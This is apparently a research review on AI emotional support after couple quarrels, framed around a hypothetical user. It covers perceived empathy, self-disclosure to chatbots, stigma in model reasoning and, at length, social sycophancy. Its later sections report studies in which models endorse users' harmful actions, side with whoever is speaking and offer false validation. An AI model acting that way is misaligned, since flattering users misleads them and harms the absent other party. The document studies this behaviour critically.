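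People also perceive less empathy in a message when they believe AI helped a person write it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared empathy ratings for medical advice labelled as coming from a human, from AI or from both. With 350 participants per label, advice labelled as human scored higher than advice labelled as AI (d = 0.27), and advice labelled "human + AI" scored no higher than advice labelled "AI". In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, some participants suspected without any prompting that AI had helped a human writer, and they found the reply less empathetic.

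This is a problem for a filter like SpeakSoftly, which suggests kinder wordings to couples. If Dana knows that Marek has it switched on, she may give him less credit for every considerate message, including the ones he wrote himself. Wolfe and colleagues' "Empathy Fog" would then reduce the value of the kind words the tool encourages. Anat Perry, one of the researchers behind the nine studies, argues in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people start to assume every message comes from AI, messages may stop seeming sincere.

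### Choosing a person anyway

Many people want a human reply even though they rate a model's higher. After comparing a human's and ChatGPT's answers to a letter, 77% of participants in the first survey by Howe and colleagues and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own. They didn't yet know which answer was ChatGPT's, and finding out might have changed some of their minds.

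The preference for humans was weaker when people had to make real choices. In the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, and about a quarter of the adults in the first and fourth studies chose AI more often than not. Curiosity may explain some of the AI choices, since most participants chose 16 or 20 times and had little to lose. But participants in the fourth study were choosing who would respond to their own troubles, and they still chose a human only 58% of the time.

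Some participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

One explanation is that a person has to make an effort to reply, which shows that the recipient matters. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this. The more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more empathetic they found it and the more heard they felt, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. Perhaps they were judging how detailed the reply was, or answering as they would have if a person had written it.

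The human writers in these studies were strangers or professionals who knew nothing about the person beyond a short description. Without a chatbot, Dana would probably turn to her sister or a friend. A friend may write a clumsier message than GPT-4, but she may also know that Marek's boss does keep him late, or that this is the fourth dinner he has missed, and she can visit in person. We can't tell from ratings of strangers' replies how much that knowledge or a visit would matter to someone in the middle of a quarrel.

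### Live and longer conversations

A model that writes one good reply may still give poor support over a long conversation. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) provides the best evidence on live support after small conflicts. Its six studies, with 3,341 employed US adults, examined support after experiences such as rude remarks and social slights. In four of the studies, participants discussed a real experience of their own with a live human or AI supporter they didn't know.

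Participants in Raveendhran and Foulk's study expected less empathy from AI than from people, and AI exceeded their expectations by more than people did. This made them see its support as more effective. However, AI can exceed expectations by more and still be less empathetic than a person. Suppose Dana expects 2 points of empathy from a chatbot and gets 4, while she expects 6 from a person and gets 5. The chatbot exceeds her expectations by 2 points and the person falls short by 1, although the person is more empathetic. Raveendhran and Foulk point out that expectations may change as people get used to AI support, so the effect may not last. They also measured the effects immediately after the conversation, so we don't know whether participants still felt better the next day.

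Whether a partner is labeled as an AI or a person may matter less once a conversation is under way. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who talked about their emotions for 25 minutes benefited about equally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. Much of the benefit may come from putting feelings into words.

A model's advantage may shrink when it has to follow a conversation. The bowel disease study in the review by Richter and colleagues found no difference in empathy overall, but raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors in excerpts where patient and doctor had exchanged several messages. The researchers suspected that it missed emotional cues from earlier messages. They used a version of ChatGPT that was already old in 2025, and newer models may well follow a conversation better.

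*A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real counselling conversations in Chinese. Each model received the conversation up to the client's latest message and wrote the next reply, which eight clinical experts rated. Huozi 3.5, a general Chinese model, scored 0.33 for empathic attunement. After training on about 100,000 replies by counsellors, it scored 1.28, and its ratings no longer differed significantly from those given to the professional counsellors.

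That result is more modest than those from online panels, and the model needed special training to achieve it. It may reflect the weakness of Huozi 3.5 more than the strictness of clinical experts. With only eight raters, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the model was as good as a counsellor. The model also had an easy start each time, because a human counsellor had conducted the conversation so far and it never had to recover from a bad reply of its own.

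None of these studies compared support from a model with support from a person over several weeks. Over that time, patterns across a model's replies could matter more than the quality of any single reply. Notsu and colleagues suggest that putting feelings into words with a model could help people think them through, but that too much validation and too many ready-made interpretations could keep them dwelling on their distress. They propose a trial comparing people who write about their feelings in a continuing exchange with AI to people who write without feedback. It would measure how much each group ruminates, among other outcomes. A trial on quarrels would also need to measure whether the two people made up.

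## Why people tell a machine what they would not tell a person

In most comparisons of supportive replies, the problem had already been described, but Dana has to decide how much of hers to reveal. She may tell her sister that Marek missed dinner but leave out that she wrote "don't come home". If she gives a chatbot the same edited story, it can respond only to what she included. Psychologists use the term self-disclosure for telling others personal information. Some people say they disclose more to a machine, especially about things they are ashamed of, and researchers have several explanations.

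### Six possible reasons

| Reason | What Dana might think | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Less fear of judgment | "It won't think I'm horrible." | People say more when they believe no human is listening, mainly about shameful things. |
| No gossip or social cost | "It doesn't know Marek." | An anonymous stranger would do almost as well as a machine. |
| No burden on a friend | "I can't ring her about this again." | People take small and repeated complaints to a machine. |
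| Constant availability | "It's one in the morning." | The advantage disappears if a person is free to talk. |
| A warm, responsive partner | "It understands me." | People say more to a warm machine than to a cold one. |
| Writing itself | "It helps to get it down." | The benefit is the same whoever reads the words. |

People may hold back because they fear the listener will judge them in the moment or gossip about them afterwards. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey technique that partly separates these two fears. Respondents write down an answer and seal it in an envelope so the interviewer doesn't see it. They answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read it later, so at least part of their caution is about the interviewer in front of them.

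Gossip probably matters more with quarrels than with many other secrets, because a friend who hears about a quarrel often knows both people. If Dana tells her sister about the dinner, her sister may still bring it up years after Dana has forgiven Marek.

Experiments rarely compare confiding in a chatbot with confiding in a friend, because they usually pair people with strangers. These strangers are also available at a set time, so participants needn't worry about waking them up or trying their patience. Even if people disclose as much to a stranger as to a chatbot, they may still tell the chatbot things they would keep from a friend.

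### Believing that no one is listening

Gratch and colleagues tested the fear of judgment by changing only what people believed about an interviewer. Participants talked to an animated character on a screen, which asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled the character and others that a person in another room was watching and controlling it. In both groups, a person actually controlled it in some sessions and software did in the rest.

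Participants who believed that a program was in control reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person was, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. They also tried less to present themselves favourably. Whether a program or a person was really in control made no difference to either result. One participant who believed that someone was observing complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

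The paper reports a Cohen's d of 0.75 for fear of evaluation, but its averages and standard errors imply a smaller effect, about 0.4. The researchers also dropped 94 of their 239 recruits, mostly for answering incorrectly when asked who controlled the character. Participants answered that question after the interview, so dropping people based on their answers may have left two groups that differed in other ways.

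These scores measure how people felt, not how much they said. According to USC Today's report on the journal version of the study, people were also more honest about their symptoms when they thought nobody was listening in. But a hidden observer in a clinical interview is more unnerving than most listeners, and Dana might be much less guarded with a friend.

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner studied the effects of disclosure. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, they randomly assigned participants to talk about either feelings or facts with a partner they believed was a chatbot or a person. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the 98 participants benefited as much from the supposed chatbot as from the supposed person, and the benefit came from talking about feelings.

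This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from putting feelings into words. But the experiment had only about 25 people for each combination of topic and partner, so it could have missed a moderate difference. In a dissertation on the same subject, Ho (2018) found that people's disclosure behaviour and future well-being did depend on who they thought their partner was. The experiment also can't show that a reader is unnecessary, because everyone had a partner who replied. Testing that would require some participants to write to nobody, as in the trial that Notsu and colleagues propose.

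### Experiments that find no advantage

*Digital Confessions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 286 people talked to a chatbot or a human. They rated their own disclosures as equally intimate in both cases. They feared judgment less with the chatbot and trusted the human more, but the only factor that directly affected intimacy was how anonymous they felt. This suggests that the social consequences of being identified matter more than the listener's opinion, at least for how intimate people consider their own disclosures.

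Results in the wider literature are similar. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled nine studies of self-disclosure and found almost no difference between disclosure to machines and disclosure to people. Hedges' g, which is read in the same way as Cohen's d, was 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21. A second analysis favoured no difference over some difference by about 11 to 1.

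The review covers studies published between 2003 and 2024. It also counted simple rule-based programs and characters that a hidden person controlled as machines, so its average may not apply to the chatbots of 2026. But the review is strong evidence against the idea that people automatically open up to anything they believe is a machine.

People may even disclose less to a chatbot than to a doctor. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The same question came from a doctor in the room, a doctor online or a chatbot, depending on the version. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the online doctor and 3.85 for the chatbot, and participants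 felt no less inhibited with the chatbot.

Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. But the gap between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant, so the result may have more to do with meeting face to face than with talking to a human. Participants who saw the online doctor also tended to agree that they had been chatting with a machine, averaging 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 for those who saw the chatbot. And admitting to hallucinations may lead to a diagnosis, which people might reasonably prefer to hear from a doctor, whereas telling a chatbot about a row over dinner would not.

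### Expecting to be judged

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to share it with a chatbot or a stranger. The analysis covered 1,894 people in three studies, and between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot. In earlier experiments by Wenger and colleagues, most participants chose a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that their participants worried more about judgment because they were choosing a partner for a conversation, while Wenger's were choosing who would write a single reply.

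Participants expected a person to be more supportive than a chatbot, by 0.79 points, but also more judgmental, by 1.32 points. These two expectations were the best predictors of their choices. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no link, was 3.25 for support and 2.25 for judgment, compared with 1.40 for the quality of advice and 1.36 for confidentiality. Confidentiality might matter more if the human were Dana's sister rather than a stranger, because her sister could tell people Dana knows.

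People who chose the chatbot expected a human to be far more judgmental, by 1.93 points, while those who chose a human expected no difference. This is the clearest evidence that fear of judgment affects whom people turn to. It doesn't show that people say more to a chatbot once the conversation begins, and the experiments that compared how much people disclosed mostly found that they don't.

Much of the fear was also misplaced. In two of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text chat with either another participant or a model (GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other), regardless of which they had chosen. Those who talked to a person found them 1.23 points less judgmental than expected, while those who talked to a model found it only 0.52 points less judgmental than expected. Applying both changes to the original gap of 1.32 points reduces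 it to about 0.6.

The human listeners were strangers instructed to be supportive and empathetic, and a mother or a colleague might be less so. But someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid being judged may never find out that a person would have been kinder than they feared.

### Warm machines, and machines that claim a past

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots the well-known theory that closeness grows when someone reveals something personal and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. If the theory holds for chatbots, warm replies should encourage people to tell them more. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people disclosed more to language-model agents that replied with empathy than to ones that gave only factual replies.

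Disclosure between people is also reciprocal, so some researchers have built chatbots that talk about themselves. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), an overview of research on conversational programs, lists several studies in which people disclosed more when the chatbot disclosed something first. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the findings as mixed. In one study, a self-disclosing chatbot led users to share deeper thoughts and emotions over time, but in another, a chatbot's deep disclosures did not create intimacy.

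A reply such as "I've snapped at my partner too" might encourage Dana to admit what she wrote, but it would be false, because a model has no partner.

People may respond more strongly to emotional conversation if they think they are talking to a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one after emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. The AI's replies contained more self-disclosure than the human ones, and people felt closer to partners who disclosed more, though this link was weak, with disclosure explaining about 6% of the variation in closeness.

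PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a similar effect on disclosure, which the researchers call modest.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, in which believing that a human was involved made people more afraid. The subject of the conversation may explain the difference. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* cites a study in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. A human-like partner may make it easier to open up when people want closeness, but harder when they feel ashamed. A quarrel can involve both. Dana, for example, may want comfort about the dinner and also have something to confess.

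*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) suggests that people may open up most to a listener that seems to follow their thinking but isn't human. Users who saw the AI as clearly non-human but similar to themselves in how it thought had 11 times the comparison group's odds of deep disclosure. The study is exploratory, and confiding deeply in a chatbot could instead lead people to believe that it thinks as they do.

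### What users say

Most of the evidence about burden and availability, which experiments with waiting strangers can't test, comes from interviews. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents, one participant used AI when they wanted to talk but couldn't bother other people "with minutiae". They added, "You can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying." Another found AI easier to open up to because it isn't human, and mentioned that it is available at any hour, but said the emotional connection was missing.

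Zhou and colleagues' review gives some support to the remark about guilt. Across eight studies, people showed less moral concern for machines than for people, including less guilt (g = −0.38). Feeling less guilty probably makes it easier to complain to a machine about the same partner for the fifth time in a week. A friend who has heard the complaint four times might ask why Dana still puts up with it, or why she keeps picking the same fight.

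People make similar comments even about interviews that have nothing to do with distress. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 participants were more comfortable with or more willing to share with an AI interviewer because they didn't feel watched or evaluated. One non-native English speaker liked that the bot showed none of the confusion or impatience that human listeners do. But according to the study, people may tell a bot less detailed stories even if they are more willing to talk to it.

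Users also report disadvantages. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) summarises interviews by Siddals and colleagues with 19 people who used language models for their mental health. Many described positive uses, but some said the chatbots lacked empathy, couldn't lead a conversation or struggled to remember things. In another study that Moore and colleagues cite, users valued the chatbots' "unconditional positive regard", but some said they spent too much time with the chatbots.

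Many people who message a chatbot about low mood seem to want to be heard more than they want advice. In *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, Chin, Baek and colleagues analysed messages about low mood sent to the chatbot SimSimi between 2016 and 2021. About 75% of the messages they classified expressed depressed feelings, and only 4% asked how to cope. The first figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers had searched for words such as "sad" and "gloomy". SimSimi picks its answers from a collection that users have taught it and is far cruder than a modern language model, so people evidently don't need a sophisticated listener to say they are miserable.

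Chin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 152,783 conversations in which users showed more emotional vulnerability to chatbots than people did on social media. That comparison favours the chatbot, since an employer or an ex may see a social media post. A private message to a close friend would be a better comparison.

Studying people who already use chatbots can show which reasons matter to them and how they phrase things when no researcher is watching, but not how many others tried a chatbot, disliked it and left, or whether users would have told a person the same things. Users also differ from other people. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* found that people who sought help from a mental health chatbot often wanted to avoid face-to-face contact or embarrassment. Leiden University (2026) reports that people with higher incomes, those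 aged 25 to 44, and married and religious people were more likely to use AI for emotional support and to view it favourably.

Shi and colleagues' experiments show that studying only willing users can be misleading. Participants rated conversations with AI clearly higher than conversations with people only if they had chosen AI. Those who wanted a human but got a model felt no more empathy from it than people felt from a human partner, although an automated analysis found the model's replies equally empathetic in both groups.

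Preferences can also change with use. After talking to a model for five minutes, 70% of participants wanted to share their next emotional experience with AI, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. In a month-long study of 981 people that the researchers ran with OpenAI, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. A survey of regular users therefore includes some people who came to prefer AI through using it.

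### Whether models judge

A chatbot can't avoid Dana at a party or think less of her at work, so the belief that it won't judge her is partly true. But its replies can still contain contempt or prejudice. Moore and colleagues tested models for prejudice by giving them short descriptions of people who had symptoms of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence, or only everyday troubles. They asked questions from sociological surveys, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door.

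GPT-4o and Meta's Llama models often gave stigmatising answers, especially about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, and larger models were not consistently better. This is only indirect evidence about how a model treats its users, because the descriptions concern a third person and the questions assume circumstances a program does not have, such as having neighbours. In a quarrel, however, a model could apply the same prejudice to the absent party. If Dana mentions that Marek used to drink heavily, a model might treat him as dangerous on that basis alone.

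Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated the test with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and added four conditions, such as bipolar disorder and eating disorders. They also had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning contained much more stigma than the answers. One model, for example, gave the fact that depression is treatable as its reason for accepting a depressed woman into the family, which implies that it might have rejected someone whose condition wasn't.

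The result for everyday troubles is the most relevant to quarrels. The man described sometimes worries, sleeps badly and argues with his family, but gets on with them fairly well. Several models treated these ordinary difficulties as symptoms of mental illness, particularly when the researchers told them to act as a therapist. Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning about him received 18 stigma labels across 42 questions, while the other models' reasoning received 40 to 58.

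Claude Opus 4.5 also did the labelling, so it was effectively evaluating its own reasoning. Its labels closely matched those of clinical experts on 100 examples (F1 0.93), but this doesn't rule out some bias in its own favour. The main count also includes statements rated only "low stigma" on the scale. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, funded the research and has a commercial interest in how chatbots compare with therapists.

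None of the eight models described mental illness as a weakness or a moral failing, although the researchers had tried to provoke such statements. That kind of stigma comes closest to condemning the speaker. These models seem more likely to tell Dana that her anger is a symptom than that she is a bad person. She might still feel judged, and being told this could distract her from what she and Marek should do about the dinner.

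There is little direct evidence about users. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of language-model users with mental health conditions in which 9% reported dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies, a category that includes errors as well as judgment. Chatbots mostly seem to lean towards approval. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave two scripted problems, one about a couple and their parents, to 17 therapists and to chatbots in May 2024. On average, the chatbots affirmed something about the user 2.3 times and offered reassurance 1.6 times, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 times for the therapists.

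A better test would have users admit to hurting someone, as Dana could by pasting in "don't come home", and then measure whether the replies condemn them. It would also need to check whether the replies acknowledge the harm, in Dana's case a threat, because a model can easily avoid condemning people by ignoring what they did.

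## When withholding judgment becomes taking the user's side

Suppose Dana pastes "Get here in ten minutes or don't come home" into a chatbot and asks if she went too far. The model answers that she was hurt and under pressure, and that people say harsh things in that state. This reply neither condemns her nor approves of the threat. Then she writes, "So it was fair, after what he did?" If the model agrees, it has approved of the threat and sided against Marek without hearing from him.

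Researchers call taking the user's side social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions or self-image more than the facts warrant. A single sycophantic reply can look like ordinary kindness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that politeness and empathy often produce the same wording, so wording alone can't identify sycophancy.

### Why models side with the user

The most obvious cause is that the model hears only one account. Dana knows why she was angry but can only guess why Marek was late, so even an honest description will make her behaviour easier to understand than his. Anthropic studied Claude conversations and found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Claude also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

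A Claude model graded about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%.

Users also objected to what Claude had said in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with such objections and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral under pressure.

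However, objections can't explain much of the gap between relationships and other topics. If the rates of 18% and 9% held for every topic, the extra objections would raise the relationship rate by only

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The actual rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall one. One-sided stories, or something else about relationships, probably matter more.

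*SyPS* (2026) found that models' judgments also shift when a user sounds confident or distressed, or seems to want validation. Tests that describe every dispute in the same neutral tone may therefore understate sycophancy. *Social Priors* (2026) cites research that traces sycophancy to models' usually unstated assumptions about the user, most often that the user wants validation. Someone who asks "Am I overreacting?" may want an honest answer, but the model may respond as if they had asked for comfort.

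Training can create this tendency. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same message, ask people which they prefer, and adjust the model to make replies like the preferred one more probable. The people choosing don't see what happens to the quarrel afterwards, and nobody asks the other party. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined several collections of such choices. For 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies also hedged slightly more often (58% compared with 54%).

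These differences are small, although training could amplify them. The collections also showed no significant preference for replies that accepted the user's version of events, which is closer to taking the user's side than offering comfort is. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger experimental evidence that people reward side-taking. Participants rated replies that took their side about 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that criticised them.

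### How often models endorse what people did

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They began with 3,027 requests for advice that already had human answers, either from Reddit users or from professional columnists. GPT-4o then graded whether each answer openly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, openly criticised it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is

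endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + critical answers)

By this measure, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, at an average rate of 87% compared with 39%. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher, which could be read as a rate of about 58%, but the difference is 48 percentage points. The models' individual rates ranged from 77% to 94%, according to the appendix to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title.

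The rate excludes answers that neither endorsed nor criticised, which were the majority from every source. The table includes them, using the preprint's counts.

| Source of the answers | Endorsed | Criticised | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
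| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% |

None of the 11 models criticised the user in more than about 7% of its answers, while people did so in 19%. For GPT-4o and Claude, the difference comes more from criticising less than from endorsing more. But the human answers came from columnists and strangers on the internet, who can be blunter than a friend.

The size of the gap also depends on the grader. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a different model and slightly different grading instructions on a sample of the same questions, and the human endorsement rate was just over 50% instead of 39%.

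The second test, which is closer to a quarrel, uses posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and had each model choose between the forum's two verdicts. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. GPT-4o, for example, cleared someone who had been pretending to a girlfriend to be broke and unemployed. *ELEPHANT* quotes its reply, which attributed the pretense to "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

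The 51% figure could reflect poor judgment rather than a tendency to side with users. Every post in the sample had a verdict against the poster, so a model that chose verdicts at random would still clear about 50% of the posters. The human figure is 0% because the researchers selected posts by the verdict in the top comment, and other commenters may have disagreed. The forum's users also have their own norms, though Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold when they use the judgments of paid online workers instead.

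However, the commenters also had only the poster's account and still blamed these posters, so the models can't have cleared them merely because the other side was missing.

The third test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. The models endorsed 47% of them on average, again counting only answers that took an explicit position. Harm to relationships was the largest category. In one statement, a person planned to keep someone waiting for a video call without giving a reason. GPT-5 replied, "It's okay to set that boundary," and suggested ways to word it, while Gemini called the plan passive-aggressive.

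### What siding does to the person who asked

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US to measure the effects of siding with the user. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o hadn't. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his family at his brother's home, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong.

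In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The conflicts had to resemble one of four examples, such as a partner getting upset about a visit to an ex's art show.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these last ratings into a score for willingness to repair. The table compares people who got a reply that took their side with people who got a critical one.

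| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chats, these percentages correspond to about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people know far more about their own conflicts than they can learn from a model.

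The preprint reproduces the instructions for the live chats, which told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathetic. Because the critical version was not neutral, some of the 25% difference between the two may come from that version making people doubt themselves. People who talked to no one might have ended up in between.

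The ally was more realistic than the critic because ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users in the same conversations at rates much closer to the ally's.

No one had decided who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds, so some participants may have been right and had little to apologise for. But the researchers had fixed each model's verdict before the participant typed anything, and the verdict still changed what people thought of their own behaviour.

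Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the imagined disputes. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a reply that took their side. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent the letters. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which probably made the reply's verdict more prominent than it would be in a normal apology.

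Siding may work partly by leaving out the other person's point of view. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the siding model's replies explained that point of view or encouraged users to consider it. The critical model's replies did so much more often. If Dana's chatbot never mentions that Marek may have felt trapped between his boss and her parents, she is less likely to think of it herself.

Participants put more trust in the replies that took their side. They rated these replies 6% to 8% higher for competence and reliability and 6% to 9% higher for moral qualities such as honesty, and they were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. A developer who judged a chatbot by ratings or return visits would therefore have a reason to preserve this behavior.

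When a reply takes the user's side, a less friendly tone is unlikely to help. In the first experiment, half the replies had a warm, human tone and half a neutral, machine-like one, but tone had no significant effect on participants' sense of being right or their willingness to repair. The confidence intervals rule out an effect of tone much larger than half a point, while taking the user's side raised the sense of being right by about 2 points.

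In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that the same reply came from either a person or an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply was worse, but it influenced them about as much. By contrast, Rubin and colleagues found that people value expressed empathy less when they think a machine wrote it. Siding with participants had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. Similarly, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a study in which labels warning about sycophancy changed people's opinion of the system without reliably reducing its influence on them.

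### When a neutral reply reads as approval

A model that gives no verdict may still seem to approve of the user's behavior. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, although their experiments had no neutral condition. Suppose the chatbot tells Dana that it has seen only her side and can't say who is in the wrong, and then helps her write her next message to Marek. She may reasonably conclude that there was nothing wrong with her last one.

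Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to prefer neutral replies and then gave it statements about harmful actions. It openly endorsed or criticised the action in fewer than 1% of its replies. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the model replied, "Your feelings are valid," and said that hard times in a relationship don't define a person's worth. The excerpt in the paper doesn't mention the harm to the girlfriend.

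Dana would be less likely to mistake the reply for approval if it also named the threat: "I can't say who was right about the dinner, but 'don't come home' is a threat."

### Giving a model both sides

If a model clears someone whom Reddit users blamed, it may be siding with the user or it may have different moral standards. *ELEPHANT* helps to separate these explanations using 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit users had cleared. GPT-4o retold each story from the point of view of the other person, who was at fault, and the model being tested judged each version separately. Any consistent standard should favour one person over the other, so a model that clears both is agreeing with whoever is speaking.

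In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had said the daughter knew nothing. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o cleared both, while Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

The 11 models from the endorsement experiments cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o, but 65% for DeepSeek-V3 and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. Judging each post by coin toss would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, so random errors alone can't explain the average. The low rates are harder to interpret, because a model that blames nearly every narrator would also have a low rate.

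*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, an early 2026 audit by Alexis Wang, found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. If the retelling leaves out the insult, a model may be right to clear the mother. Using only the accurate retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Real users leave things out too, so the flawed stories may be fairly realistic, but they make it harder to tell a biased model from a misinformed one.

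The test also forces a choice between two verdicts. In Dana and Marek's case, the best answer might be that both behaved badly.

*ELEPHANT* also measures three other behaviours in single replies. On ordinary requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. These figures are weaker evidence of siding, because Dana and Marek can both be upset and a model does nothing wrong by recognising this in both of them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes that a model can validate the user or soften its wording without changing its judgment.

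### Newer models and consumer chatbots

Nearly all tests of sycophancy use an API, a connection for software developers. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the ELEPHANT tests on newer models through both kinds of access. The table combines all four measures, so it counts comfort and hedging as well as siding with the user.

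| Model | Through the API | On the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 61% |

Someone like Dana would therefore usually get more agreeable replies than those in the API tests. ChatGPT-5.3 also cleared both sides of a dispute 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. Claude's largest increase was 31 points in hedging, which matters less.

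DeepSeek, by contrast, cleared both sides in 82% of pairs through its API and 43% on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may be part of the reason, but this doesn't explain why DeepSeek behaved so differently through the API and on the website. Hidden instructions on the website are a simpler explanation, though the study couldn't test for them.

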